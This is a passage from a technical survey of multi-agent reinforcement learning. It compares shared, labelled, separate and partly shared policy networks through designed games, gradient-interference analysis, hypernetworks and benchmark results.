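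The lowest figure comes from games with two players and two actions. In these games, the best shared policy randomises when choosing different actions gives a higher payoff than either matching pair, which happens a third of the time if the three payoffs are independent and random. Real tasks do not have random payoffs, so the percentages do not estimate how often trained teams are unstable. They do show that instability requires no unusual structure, only that choosing different actions sometimes gives a higher payoff than matching.

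The simulations also measured how much payoff players could lose through instability. In each unstable game, Emmons and colleagues altered the players' payoffs by a vanishingly small amount, in the most damaging way, and let every player switch to its best response at the same time. The average payoff fell by between 56% and 90%, depending on the setting. The taxis' payoff would fall by a third, from 1.5 to 1, if each came to value the trip to work very slightly more, because both would drive there. This is a worst case, in which all agents switch at once and completely. Taxis that took turns to adjust would reach the divided roles instead.

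A single search often missed the best known strategy. Its success rate was as high as 93% in small random games and as low as 24% in larger games. Ten searches from different starting points found the best known strategy in at least 87% of games.

### The cost of identical behaviour

The taxis lose a quarter of the best payoff, but the loss can be far larger. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider an even number *n* of agents that each choose 0 or 1. The team receives 1 if the first half of the agents all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the reverse, and nothing otherwise. If a type-blind policy chooses 0 with probability *q*, the expected reward is

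$$2\,q^{n/2}(1-q)^{n/2}$$

The expected payoff of a shared policy is highest at *q* = ½, where it equals 2/2ⁿ. Agents with separate policies can always receive 1, so the best shared policy earns only 2/2ⁿ of the optimum.

The loss grows this quickly because only two of the 2ⁿ possible combinations of choices earn anything. The table compares Kuba and colleagues' game with two milder ones. In one of these, any even split earns 1. In the other, the reward is 1 − 4(*f* − ½)², where *f* is the fraction of agents that choose 1, so a nearly even split earns nearly the full reward. In all three games, the best type-blind policy chooses 1 with probability ½, and the best possible reward is 1.

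| Agents | Only two particular splits pay | Any even split pays | Nearly even splits pay nearly as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.0078 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 0.00003 | 0.20 | 0.94 |

With 16 agents, a team whose members behave identically loses almost all of the payoff in one game and 6% in another, although both games reward an even division of the team. The loss depends on how precisely the agents have to coordinate. If the agents in the last game could choose any amount between 0 and 1, and *f* were the average amount, they could all choose ½ and lose nothing.

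That is an instance of a more general result in *Optimal Policies for Convex Symmetric Stochastic Dynamic Teams and their Mean-field Limit* (2019), which proves that identical policies are optimal for interchangeable agents if the team's cost is a convex function of their policies. The proof takes any set of policies, reorders them among the agents in every possible way, and averages the results. With a convex cost, the average is at least as good as the original, and it is the same for every agent. The taxi game's cost is not convex, because averaging its two best assignments of roles gives two taxis that toss coins, which is worse than either assignment. *Decentralized Exchangeable Stochastic Dynamic Teams in Continuous-time* (2024) drops the convexity requirement and studies when identical randomised policies are still optimal or nearly so.

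Kuba and colleagues also present an experiment as an empirical check of their proposition. They trained agents that each control some of a simulated robot's joints, using a method that updates the agents one after another. Sharing weights made the final performance worse, more so with six agents than with two. This fits the proposition but does not test it, because the robots' task is not the kind of game the proposition covers and sharing also disrupted the training method. Kuba and colleagues note that sharing added variance and broke the method's guarantee of steady improvement.

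The proposition compares the best shared policy with the best separate policies, and does not cover which policies training finds. When 16 agents start by choosing at random, the team is rewarded about once in 33,000 attempts, whether or not the agents share weights. Separate policies could eventually settle on one of the two splits, but at first they would rarely receive a reward to learn from.

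### Agents with different actions

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Global Parameter-sharing in Physically Heterogeneous Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, construct a variant with two groups of *N* agents, in which one group has some actions that the other lacks. The team receives 1 only if every agent chooses the action whose number matches its own position in its group. If a shared policy gives a total probability ρ to the *N* required actions, it does best to spread it evenly, and the expected reward is

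$$\left(\frac{\rho}{N}\right)^{2N}$$

Even if ρ is 1, this is only 1/16 for two groups of two and 1/65,536 for two groups of four.

Yu and colleagues' remedy, a "unified action space", resembles one of Terry and colleagues' methods. The shared policy has an output for every action, and a mask blocks the actions that an agent lacks. In the strategy game StarCraft, for example, medical units can move and heal, while soldiers can move and attack. Yu and colleagues conclude that with masks the shared policy reaches the full reward of 1 in their example.

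But the masks only distinguish the two groups. Agents within a group still have the same probabilities although they need different actions, so the best expected reward is still 1/*N*²ᴺ. The loss in this example comes entirely from differences within each group, because agents in the same position in the two groups need the same action. Masks would solve a game in which all the medical units had to heal and all the soldiers had to attack. In the game that Yu and colleagues describe, agents would also need labels for their positions.

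### When individual scores cannot describe the team's reward

*Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) examines a game like the taxis', in which two agents receive 1 if they choose different actions and 0 otherwise. A type-blind policy earns at most 0.5 on average. Separate policies trained by policy gradient can learn one of the two best outcomes.

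Fu and colleagues also show that value decomposition fails in this game, whether or not the agents share weights. These methods learn a score for each agent's actions and combine the scores into an estimate of the team's reward. The estimate must be highest when every agent takes its own highest-scoring action, so each agent can choose its action separately.

No set of scores reproduces the actual rewards. If agent 1 scores action 1 above action 2, the estimate for agent 1 taking action 2 while agent 2 takes action 1 must be below the maximum, although this outcome earns the full reward. If each agent scores its two actions equally, all four combinations must have the same estimate, although two of them earn nothing.

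Agents with separate scores could still reach a good result if the scores underrated one of the two best outcomes, so that agent 1 preferred action 1 and agent 2 preferred action 2. If the agents share one set of scores that ignores their types, both prefer the same action and earn nothing, unless they break ties at random. Sharing therefore does more harm here than it does to a policy that can choose actions at random.

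In a longer version of the game, called Bridge, two agents start at opposite ends of a narrow bridge and must swap places, so one has to step aside. Each receives a penalty at every step in proportion to its distance from its goal. The table shows the average final reward over three runs, where values closer to zero are better. QMIX and QPLEX are value decomposition methods, and the other three use policy gradients.

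| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| QPLEX | −1.48 |
| QMIX | −1.18 |
| Type-blind shared policy | −0.64 |
| Shared policy with agent labels | −0.48 |
| Separate policies | −0.48 |
| Best possible | −0.48 |

Fu and colleagues recommend always giving the policy information about which agent it is acting for, and trying separate policies if there are few agents. To let one policy produce several good outcomes, they propose an "auto-regressive" policy, in which the agents choose in sequence and each sees the earlier choices. In a game where four agents must each pick a different action from the same four, 24 of the 256 combinations are correct. Separate policies settled on one of these, while the auto-regressive policy learned all 24. However, the agents have to communicate their choices before acting, and training converges more slowly, especially with many agents.

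Memory can also help identical players coordinate when a game repeats. Tewolde and colleagues describe identical players that choose at random until they coordinate and then repeat what worked. The taxis could toss coins each day until they go to different places, and then keep those destinations. They could do this with identical weights because each would remember its own destination. They would need two days on average to coordinate, and their average payoff would approach 2 over time.

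### What labels change

The proofs that sharing a policy can cause large losses all concern type-blind policies, which do not observe the agent's type. In *HyperMARL*, Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024) note this restriction in their proof for a game that rewards agents for acting differently from each other. Giving the policy each agent's label removes these losses in principle, because one shared policy can then match any set of separate ones. But Tessera and colleagues find that labelled policies often fail to specialise in practice.

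In the taxi game, labels let Auto and Mobile have different probabilities, so tossing coins is no longer a local optimum. The gradient is still zero there, but any small difference between the taxis grows until they divide the work. In the game with ten robots, all of them playing *a* is deterministic, so it remains a local optimum even if each robot has a label or its own network. Training that starts nearby will stay there, and the robots will never learn the division of roles that has a slightly higher payoff.

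## Small designed games that test whether labelled agents specialise

Researchers have used small designed games to test whether training finds the specialised policies that labels make possible. They know the best possible reward in advance, so a low score points to a failure of training rather than an impossible task. They can also change one input at a time. The games cannot show how often the same failure occurs in larger tasks. They are also all cooperative, meaning every agent can do as well as possible at the same time, so they provide no evidence about agents whose interests partly conflict, such as the two sellers.

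### Two games with opposite demands

In the October 2025 version of their study, Tessera and colleagues use two games in which *n* agents each choose one of *n* actions. If *k* agents choose the same action, each of them receives

$$\frac{1}{k}\ \text{ in the Specialisation Game}, \qquad \frac{1}{n-k+1}\ \text{ in the Synchronisation Game}$$

The first game rewards agents for choosing different actions, and the second rewards them for all choosing the same one. In the second game, if one of 16 agents chooses a different action, the other 15 receive only ½ each.

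In the Specialisation Game, the *k* agents that choose the same action split a reward of 1. The team's total reward is therefore the number of different actions chosen, and the average reward is that number divided by *n*.

Each episode has ten rounds, and every agent sees all agents' actions from the previous round. Tessera and colleagues trained separate policies, a type-blind shared policy and a shared policy with labels, using the basic policy gradient update with 10,000 training steps and ten random seeds. The table shows the average reward, and its last column shows the expected reward of agents that choose at random.

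| Game and number of agents | Separate | Type-blind | Labelled | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialisation, 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Specialisation, 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Specialisation, 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Synchronisation, 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Synchronisation, 4 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Synchronisation, 16 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.07 |

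The type-blind policy scores 1/*n* in the Specialisation Game, which means all the agents took the same action. They all see the same previous round, but they could still take different actions by randomising. Two agents that toss coins average 0.75, which Tessera and colleagues prove is the most a type-blind policy can earn. Sixteen agents that choose at random use about ten different actions. Training should lead the agents to choose at random, because an agent does better with actions that the others choose less often.

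The most likely explanation for the lower scores is that each agent took its most probable action during evaluation instead of drawing one at random. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, 2026) report both kinds of evaluation for the game that Fu and colleagues studied, which rewards two agents only if their actions differ. Six existing methods scored 0 when agents took their most probable action and 0.5 when they sampled actions from the same policies. If agents here also took their most probable action, the type-blind scores of 1/*n* and 1.00 both follow from running one network on one input, and an untrained network would get the same scores.

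With 16 agents, separate policies score the same as random choice in both games, so there is no sign that these agents learned anything in the time available. Separate policies clearly beat random choice only in the Specialisation Game with two agents.

The labelled agents' average score of 0.13 among 16 agents means that they used only about two different actions. Any agent could have raised its reward to 1 by switching to an unused action, so this behaviour is not an equilibrium. The labelled agents acted too much alike to specialise, and in the Synchronisation Game their actions still differed slightly too much.

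### Updates that undo one another

Tessera and colleagues attribute the failure to gradient interference, in which one agent's learning update undoes another's because both act on the same weights. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) derives the size of this effect for a single agent whose task changes between phases, and the same formula applies to several agents. Let *g*ᵢ be agent *i*'s own-policy gradient. After a small pooled update with step size α, the reward that agent *i* would earn if it alone used the new weights changes by approximately

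$$\frac{\alpha}{n}\Big(\lVert g_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}\langle g_i, g_j\rangle\Big)$$

The first term is the benefit from agent *i*'s own experience and is never negative. The second term adds up the effects of the other agents' updates. The inner product ⟨*g*ᵢ, *g*ⱼ⟩ is positive if the two agents' gradients point in similar directions, zero if they are at right angles, and negative if they conflict.

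A network with no hidden layer shows why labels may not prevent conflict. Its preference for action A over action B is the sum of the weights on its active inputs. With 16 agents, the previous round activates 16 inputs, one for each agent's action, and the label activates one more. Suppose agent 1 does well with A, so the update raises each of its 17 active weights by one unit. Agent 1's preference for A then rises by 17 units, but every other agent's rises by 16, because they all see the same previous round and differ only in their labels.

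If agent 2 would do better with B, its update pushes the same 16 weights back down. When the two updates are equally strong, the formula implies that agent 2's update cancels 16/17 of the benefit of agent 1's. The agents can still separate gradually through their label weights, while random variation in rewards keeps moving the 16 common weights and therefore both agents' preferences.

To measure conflict, Tessera and colleagues use the cosine similarity between two agents' gradients:

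$$\cos(g_i, g_j) = \frac{\langle g_i, g_j\rangle}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In the simple network it would be −16/17, or about −0.94. In the Specialisation Game, the labelled network's cosine similarities were negative.

The most telling result came when Tessera and colleagues removed the observation of the previous round, so that the labelled network received only the label. The network then scored higher in the Specialisation Game for every number of agents they tried. The gradients of different agents were nearly at right angles, as the simple example predicts, because no two agents have an active input in common without the observation.

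Agents can ignore the previous round in this game without doing worse, because the best solution is for each agent to stick to its own action. Part of the gain may also come from the network's state before training. An untrained network that receives only labels tends to favour different actions for different agents, whereas adding 16 common inputs pushes it towards the same action for everyone.

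A single-round version of the game provides cleaner evidence because, with no previous round to observe, the label is the only input that varies. Labelled networks stayed close to the best possible reward with up to 32 agents, far above random choice. The same networks reached the best reward in the one-round Synchronisation Game, where separate policies did worse as the number of agents grew. Labels are therefore enough for a shared network to learn either behaviour, but it has difficulty when it must also process an observation.

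### Is the network simply too small?

A shared network might fail because it has too few weights to store several behaviours. Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, using the game Blind-Particle Spread. Each agent must move to the landmark of its own colour, but it cannot see any agent's colour, including its own. A type-blind policy can only send all agents to a compromise position between the landmarks. With labels, a network can learn from rewards which colour each agent has.

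Christianos and colleagues kept the number of agents at ten and increased the number of colours from one to eight. Separate policies learned the task easily, but the labelled network's performance fell sharply once there were three colours. They then widened the network in proportion to the number of colours, to about 18,000 weights per colour, so that it had roughly as many weights in total as a set of separate networks, one for each colour. It still failed to learn the tasks, so they concluded that the cause was interference, not a lack of capacity. They did not measure the agents' gradients, so the interference explanation was a conjecture until later studies.

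In a test with 30 agents, five colours and a different observation format for each colour, separate policies earned −398, labelled agents −948 and type-blind agents −1,423 (closer to zero is better). The labels therefore removed less than half of the loss from sharing.

Later work agrees that agents' gradients conflict but differs on how. *GradPS* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) finds "futile neurons", units in the shared network whose updates cancel out because different agents push them in opposite directions. *HPS*, a sharing method from 2026, splits each update to a unit's weights into a change in the weights' direction and a change in their size. Agents' updates largely agreed on the direction and conflicted mostly over the size. If so, giving agents entirely separate weights would discard updates on which they agree.

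The cosine similarity can also miss conflict. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) studied a single model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics and question answering together. The cosine similarity between the two tasks' gradients over the whole model stayed near zero throughout training, yet performance on mathematics later dropped. Measuring over all of a network's weights can hide conflict in a small part of it. A clearly negative value, such as the one for labelled agents, is therefore stronger evidence of conflict than a value near zero is of its absence.

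### Generating each agent's weights from its label

The remedy that Tessera and colleagues propose is a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. It takes agent *i*'s label, written *e*ᵢ, and produces that agent's policy weights:

$$\theta_i = h_\psi(e_i)$$

Training adjusts only ψ, the hypernetwork's weights, which all agents share. The resulting policy receives the observation but not the label.

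The simplest version gives each agent its own row of numbers *W*ᵢ and adds a common row *b*, so agent *i*'s weights are θᵢ = *W*ᵢ + *b*. Without *b*, the agents would have separate policies. Because *b* is shared, an update from agent 1's experience changes both *W*₁ and *b*, and agent 1's weights move twice as far as the other agents' weights. The corresponding ratio in the simple network above was 17 to 16. The cosine similarity between two agents' updates cannot fall below −½. A second version gives each agent a short list of learned numbers, called an embedding, and passes it through a hidden layer. The agents share more in this version, and nothing guarantees that their weights will differ.

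A label given to an ordinary network as an input also creates some private weights, which connect the label to the first layer. These weights add a fixed amount to each unit in that layer, and all agents share everything after it. A hypernetwork lets the label change every weight in the policy.

For a team with a common reward, the gradient for the hypernetwork is

$$\nabla_\psi J = \sum_i \underbrace{\nabla_\psi h_\psi(e_i)}_{\text{label}}\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log \pi_{\theta_i}(a_i \mid o_i)\big]}_{\text{experience}}$$

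where *A* is the advantage, which measures how much better an outcome was than the critic expected. The second factor is the usual policy gradient for agent *i*'s own weights. The first translates a change in those weights into a change in ψ, and it depends only on the label. Tessera and colleagues call this decoupling. They argue that it reduces interference because it averages the noise in each agent's experience before combining the agents. Averaging first cannot be the whole explanation, since multiplying each sample by a constant and then averaging gives the same result. The difference from an ordinary labelled network is that the first factor really is constant, whatever the agent observes.

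Three experiments support the idea. In the Specialisation Game, hypernetworks scored higher than the ordinary labelled network and their gradients conflicted less. In Dispersion, a simulated task where four agents must each collect a different piece of food, hypernetworks matched separate policies, but labelled networks with as many trainable weights did not. In the third experiment, Tessera and colleagues fed the observation into the hypernetwork along with the label, which breaks the decoupling. Performance fell in Dispersion and in a task where 17 agents control a simulated humanoid. That change also makes the policy's weights vary from moment to moment, so the drop might not come from interference alone.

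Tessera and colleagues then compared the hypernetworks with other methods in 22 scenarios.

| Tasks | Agents | Result for hypernetworks |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | 4 | Matched separate policies, while labelled sharing did worse even with twice the training |
| Navigation to shared, different or mixed goals | 2 to 8 | Usually matched or beat both alternatives, with the clearest lead at 8 agents |
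| Simulated robots, with an agent for each group of joints | 2 to 17 | Highest score on three of four robots in the main comparison, and the only shared policy to learn stably on the humanoid |
| SMAX, a simplified StarCraft | 2 to 20 | About the same as an ordinary shared policy |
| Blind-Particle Spread | 15 to 30 | About the same as separate policies |

The advantage was largest where agents had to behave differently and rewards were sparse. In Navigation, which rewards agents for every bit of progress, labelled networks with two and four agents kept up even when the goals differed. In Blind-Particle Spread with 30 agents in five equal groups, labelled sharing earned −835, compared with −403 for separate policies and −418 for the hypernetwork. Tessera and colleagues tuned the hypernetwork for each of these scenarios but kept the original settings for the other methods, which may favour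 it slightly.

The hypernetwork also learned how similar the agents should be. In Navigation with four agents, the agents' embeddings began at right angles to each other, a cosine distance of 1. After training, the average distance had fallen to 0.88 when the agents shared one goal and was 1.01 when they had four different goals.

Hypernetworks need more trainable weights than separate policies when there are few agents, although the number hardly grows as agents are added. They are also sensitive to their settings. In a 20-agent SMAX battle, the best hypernetwork won 45% of the time, but one with larger embeddings and an extra hidden layer won only 9%. The best ordinary shared policy won 42%, and its difference from the best hypernetwork was within the margin of error.

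### Other tests of labels

Labels can matter even when all the agents have the same goal. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yamaguchi (2025) trained agents that shared one Q-learning network to reach a single goal square on a grid. An episode succeeded if every agent arrived. With labels, agents succeeded often on small, uncrowded grids, unreliably in an intermediate range, and almost never on large or crowded ones.

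Without labels, this pattern disappeared. Success was the same at every density, and the agents never reached the coordinated state that labelled agents reached on small grids. The gradients were often several times larger than with labels. Yamaguchi attributes this to identical agents pushing the weights in the same direction, so that random errors add up, whereas under interference updates cancel.

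Yamaguchi also argues that removing labels eliminates "kernel drift", the change in each agent's environment as the other agents learn, citing as evidence that the errors in the network's predictions varied little. But agents with identical policies still change them during training, so each agent's environment still changes. The comparison covered only the two smaller grid sizes and did not include separate policies, so it shows that labels affected this shared network but not whether sharing was a good choice.

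A smaller result points the same way. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that success at Simple Spread, a task in which agents must cover different landmarks, rose from 55% to about 71% when the shared network received each agent's label and previous action. This is weak evidence about labels because the experiment used a single random seed and added both inputs at once.

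Patil and colleagues replace permanent labels with temporary ones. At every step, each agent draws a random number and broadcasts it. These numbers rank the agents, and each agent ignores those ranked below it when it processes information about its teammates. Two agents with the same weights and the same view of the task can therefore act differently. In the game that gives a reward only if all agents choose different actions, this method succeeded every time with two agents and two actions, and with three agents and three actions. However, a network trained with two agents and three actions always failed with three agents.

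With five agents, training did not converge, even when Patil and colleagues added intermediate rewards. The chance that *n* agents who choose at random all pick different actions is *n*!/*n*ⁿ, which is 50% for two agents, 22% for three and under 4% for five. As in Kuba and colleagues' game, rewards soon become too rare to learn from as agents are added. The Specialisation Game does not have this problem because every additional action in use raises the team's reward, so something else, such as interference, must explain the labelled agents' poor scores there.

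## Benchmark comparisons of shared, separate and partly shared policies

Benchmarks are standard tasks on which researchers compare training methods. They are much larger than the designed games, and they show whether shared, separate or partly shared weights earn more reward for a given amount of training. They show little about equilibria, because in nearly all of them the agents have a common reward or barely get in each other's way, and researchers usually report only the reward. Agents can earn a high reward without being in equilibrium, or be in equilibrium with a low reward, as happened with the taxis that toss coins and the language models trained on summed rewards. Few benchmark studies test for equilibrium directly by continuing to train one agent while the others keep the finished policy.

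Five families of tasks come up repeatedly.

| Benchmark | What the agents do | How the agents differ |
|---|---|---|
| Particle tasks | Move to landmarks on a plane, sometimes sending messages | Sometimes in their goals |
| Level-based foraging | Collect food on a grid, where some items need several agents | In skill level |
| Multi-robot warehouse | Deliver requested shelves, with no reward before a delivery | Usually not at all |
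| StarCraft (SMAC and its more random successor, SMACv2) | Control one unit each in a battle | Often in the type of unit |
| Multi-Agent MuJoCo | Control some joints each of one simulated robot | In the body part they move |

### Shared against separate policies

In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) ran nine algorithms on 25 tasks with two to ten agents, using five random seeds. They trained each algorithm with separate networks and again with one shared network that received agent labels. Averaged over the algorithms, sharing gave higher returns everywhere except in two small matrix games, and the gain was largest where rewards were sparse.

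A year later, Christianos and colleagues ran similar comparisons on tasks with agents of different types. In their warehouse task, for example, each robot is rewarded only for shelves of its own colour, which it cannot see, and the two kinds of robot have different actions. They added a fourth arrangement, in which an algorithm sorts the agents into groups and trains one policy per group. The table gives the agents' highest total reward during training.

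| Task | Agents | Separate | Type-blind | Labelled | One policy per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured landmarks, 3 colours | 15 | −190 | −612 | −221 | −180 |
| Coloured landmarks, 5 colours | 30 | −401 | −1,438 | −547 | −372 |
| Coloured landmarks, 4 colours, different sensors | 200 | Too costly to run | −6,825 | −4,086 | −2,523 |
| Warehouse, 2 colours | 4 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 7.0 |
| Warehouse, 2 colours | 16 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 21.3 | 32.3 |
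| Foraging, 3 skill levels | 12 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| StarCraft battle MMM2, 3 unit types | 10 | 72 | 129 | 168 | 179 |

Separate policies beat a labelled shared policy in the landmark task, where every step gives an agent feedback about its own goal. They almost completely failed in the warehouse with 16 robots. A robot that explores at random seldom delivers the right shelf, and with separate weights the other 15 learn nothing when it does. In the StarCraft battle, even a type-blind shared policy beat separate ones, although the team included medical units that heal rather than attack. Christianos and colleagues suggest that the units mostly need to act alike, for example by attacking the same enemy, and that sharing also makes it easier to learn from a common reward.

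Reporting the highest score reached during training favours methods whose scores fluctuate, and some of these gaps are within the noise. In MMM2, the labelled score has a standard deviation of 30, so it is indistinguishable from the grouped score.

Later work has mostly confirmed that whether sharing helps depends on the task. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared shared and separate policies on two tasks from each of three benchmarks, using five seeds and MAPPO, a widely used version of PPO whose critic sees the whole team's situation. Sharing was critical in StarCraft, made little difference in the particle tasks, and brought no benefit in Multi-Agent MuJoCo. In *Prism*, Kim, Oh and Kim (2026) tested two other algorithms and found that shared policies did better than separate ones in foraging and SMACv2 but worse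 in MuJoCo. In *CocoRNA* (2026), several agents cooperate to design an RNA sequence that folds into a given shape, each working on a different part of the problem. Sharing one policy lowered their score slightly.

### Robots that only appear to differ

A type-blind policy can still produce different behaviour when the agents' observations differ. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023) call this apparent heterogeneity in *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning*, and they tested how robust it is to imperfect sensors. Their robots broadcast their observations to each other. In one setup all the robots used the same weights without a label, and in the other each robot had its own weights.

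In the simplest test, a heavy robot and a light one move along a line. The team earns more the faster its fastest member goes and the less energy it uses, so the heavy robot should stand still. Both start at rest, so under a shared policy both push equally hard. The light robot picks up speed sooner, and once their velocities differ, the policy has the faster robot keep pushing and the slower one rest. This earns the best possible reward until noise is added to the velocity readings. Then the heavy robot sometimes appears to be the faster one and starts to move. Under separate policies, the heavy robot learns to stay still whatever it observes.

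Another test places two identical robots at opposite ends of a corridor that is wide enough for only one, with two recesses in the middle. Separate policies solved the task within about 20 training iterations of 200 episodes each. The shared policy needed about 300 iterations because it had to learn to use the robots' positions and velocities to determine which one gives way. After training, both approaches succeeded in all ten simulated trials, within 15 seconds.

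Bettini and colleagues repeated the trials with two real wheeled robots. The separate policies did as well as in simulation, but the shared policy finished only five of ten runs within a minute. The robots' positions in the corridor are symmetric, so the shared policy can distinguish the advancing robot from the retreating one only by velocity, and real velocity estimates are noisy. Under the shared policy, the robots kept swapping roles and moved back and forth near the recesses.

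The shared policy fails completely if the agents' observations don't reflect the relevant difference between them. In a third task, a large and a small robot carry a bar through a wall with one large gap and one small gap. The robots do not observe their own size, and the shared policy never got them through. In a variant with equal robots and a lopsided bar, the robots can detect the difference from how they move. Shared and separate policies both solved this version without noise, but with moderate noise during training, the separate policies succeeded more than 80% of the time and the shared policy less than 40%.

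These are good demonstrations of how a type-blind policy without memory can fail. They are not evidence against sharing in general, because a label would tell the corridor robots apart at every moment, and the robots' sizes would be an obvious type to give the policy. Bettini and colleagues tested neither labels nor sizes. They cite the results of Christianos and colleagues as evidence that labels work poorly.

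### Updating unlike agents one after another

Methods for agents with separate networks also have problems. Kuba and colleagues illustrate one with two agents that each draw a number from a bell curve and both receive the product of the two numbers. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. Agent 1's is initially centred on −0.25 and agent 2's on 0.25, so the expected reward is about −0.06. Agent 1 gains by moving its centre up, because agent 2's number is positive on average. Agent 2 gains by moving its centre down, because agent 1's number is negative on average. If the training method lets both centres move by 1 at the same time, they end at 0.75 and −0.75 and the expected reward falls to about −0.56, although either move alone would have raised it.

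Their remedy is to update the agents in sequence. Agent 1 moves to 0.75, then agent 2 takes that move into account and moves up to 1.25 instead of down, and the reward rises to 0.94. Kuba and colleagues prove that such updates never lower the team's expected reward if each policy changes only a little and the calculations are exact. Their two algorithms are HATRPO and HAPPO.

In practice, agent 2 reuses the episodes collected before agent 1 changed, weighting each by how much more likely agent 1's action has become. With many agents, these weights multiply. If 16 agents have each made their action in an episode 1.5 times as likely, the seventeenth agent's weight for that episode is about 657. In *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates*, Le and Ta (2026) found that the variance of the learning signal reached about a million on a simulated humanoid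 with 17 agents. They cap the combined weight at 1, which keeps the variance bounded however many agents there are. They prove that the capped method reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium when the agents have separate policies, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of updates. They report only rewards from their experiments, using at least three seeds for each task.

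Sequential updates fit badly with shared weights, since updating agent 1 also changes agent 2's policy before its turn. Le and Ta tested the combination on three StarCraft battles with 6 to 10 agents, interleaving the agents' updates to keep the network from forgetting what it had just learned for one of them. The original HAPPO was erratic on all three and never learned the task in some runs on MMM2. The capped version was stable and performed about as well as MAPPO, which pools all the agents' data in one update. This test gives no reason to prefer sequential updating to pooling when agents share a network, though sequential updating has a clear purpose when they have their own.

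### Partial sharing by grouping agents

Partial sharing tries to keep the extra data that sharing provides while letting agents that need to behave differently do so. The most direct way is to share only among similar agents. The difficulty is finding out which agents are similar, and Christianos and colleagues do this before any policy is trained:

1. Let all the agents act at random, and record what each observes, does and receives.
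2. Train a model to predict an agent's next observation and reward from its current observation, its action, and a code of five numbers that depends only on the agent's index.
3. Group the agents whose codes are close together.
4. Train one policy for each group.

The model can identify an agent only by its code, so two agents get clearly different codes only if the environment responds to them differently. The groups matched the agents' true types in all the tasks, although neither the agents nor the model could observe those types. Training too few groups lowered the reward, while training too many did little harm. With 30 agents, a training step took a little over half as long as it did with separate networks.

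Christianos and colleagues point out two weaknesses of grouping agents before they have learned anything. Agents whose tasks diverge late in an episode may look identical when they act randomly. Identical agents that ought to divide the work, like the two taxis, will also be grouped together.

Hu and colleagues address these weaknesses by regrouping during training. They measure how different two agents are with

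$$d_{ij} = \sum_x p(x)\, D\big[F_i(\cdot\mid x),\, F_j(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

where *x* is a situation, *p*(*x*) is how often it occurs, and *F* is whatever is being compared, such as the agents' rewards or policies. *D* is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose that in one situation seller A charges 4 with probability 0.9 and seller B with probability 0.2, and otherwise they charge 6. Then 0.7 of the probability has to move by a price gap of 2, so *D* is 1.4. If they behave identically in the only other situation, and both situations are equally common, their distance is 0.7.

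In larger tasks, Hu and colleagues compare learned summaries of the distributions. At regular intervals, their algorithm, HetDPS, uses recent training data to measure the distances between agents, regroups them, and matches the new groups to the old ones so that each new group can inherit a trained policy. HetDPS mainly compares how the environment responds to the agents. An earlier method compared only the agents' policies, but agents that start with a shared policy may look alike simply because they have not yet learned to differ.

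HetDPS matched or beat the other sharing methods in all the landmark and StarCraft tasks Hu and colleagues tried. Changing its regrouping interval from 20 to 2,000 updates hardly affected the landmark scores. But HetDPS trained at 71% of the speed of full sharing, while fully separate policies trained at 95% of that speed. Saving time is therefore not always a reason to share, at least with this many agents and networks this small.

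### Masks

Another approach keeps one network but has each agent use a different part of it. A typical algorithm goes as follows:

1. Create one network for all the agents, and for each agent a mask that switches off some of its units or connections.
2. Choose each agent's actions with its own masked version of the network.
3. Update only the weights that the agent's mask leaves on.
4. If the masks are learnable, adjust them too, with a bonus for masks that differ between agents.

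If every mask switches off a random half of the units, two agents share half of their active units, and each can use the other half without interference from that teammate. *Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Sung, 2023) gives each agent a fixed mask of this kind. *Adaptive parameter sharing for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2023) assigns a region of the network to each type of agent. Kaleidoscope (2024) learns a separate mask value for every connection and every agent.

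Masks on individual connections take a lot of memory. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, 16 agents need 16 masks of 65,536 numbers as well as the weights themselves, which is slightly more than 16 separate layers would take. Prism reduces this by masking something smaller. Any weight matrix *W* is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength, and this decomposition is called the singular value decomposition. All agents use the same patterns, but each agent adjusts their strengths:

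$$W_i = \sum_j s_j\, m_{ij}\, u_j v_j^{\top}, \qquad m_{ij} = \max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{s_j}{s_{\max}} - \tau_{ij}\Big)$$

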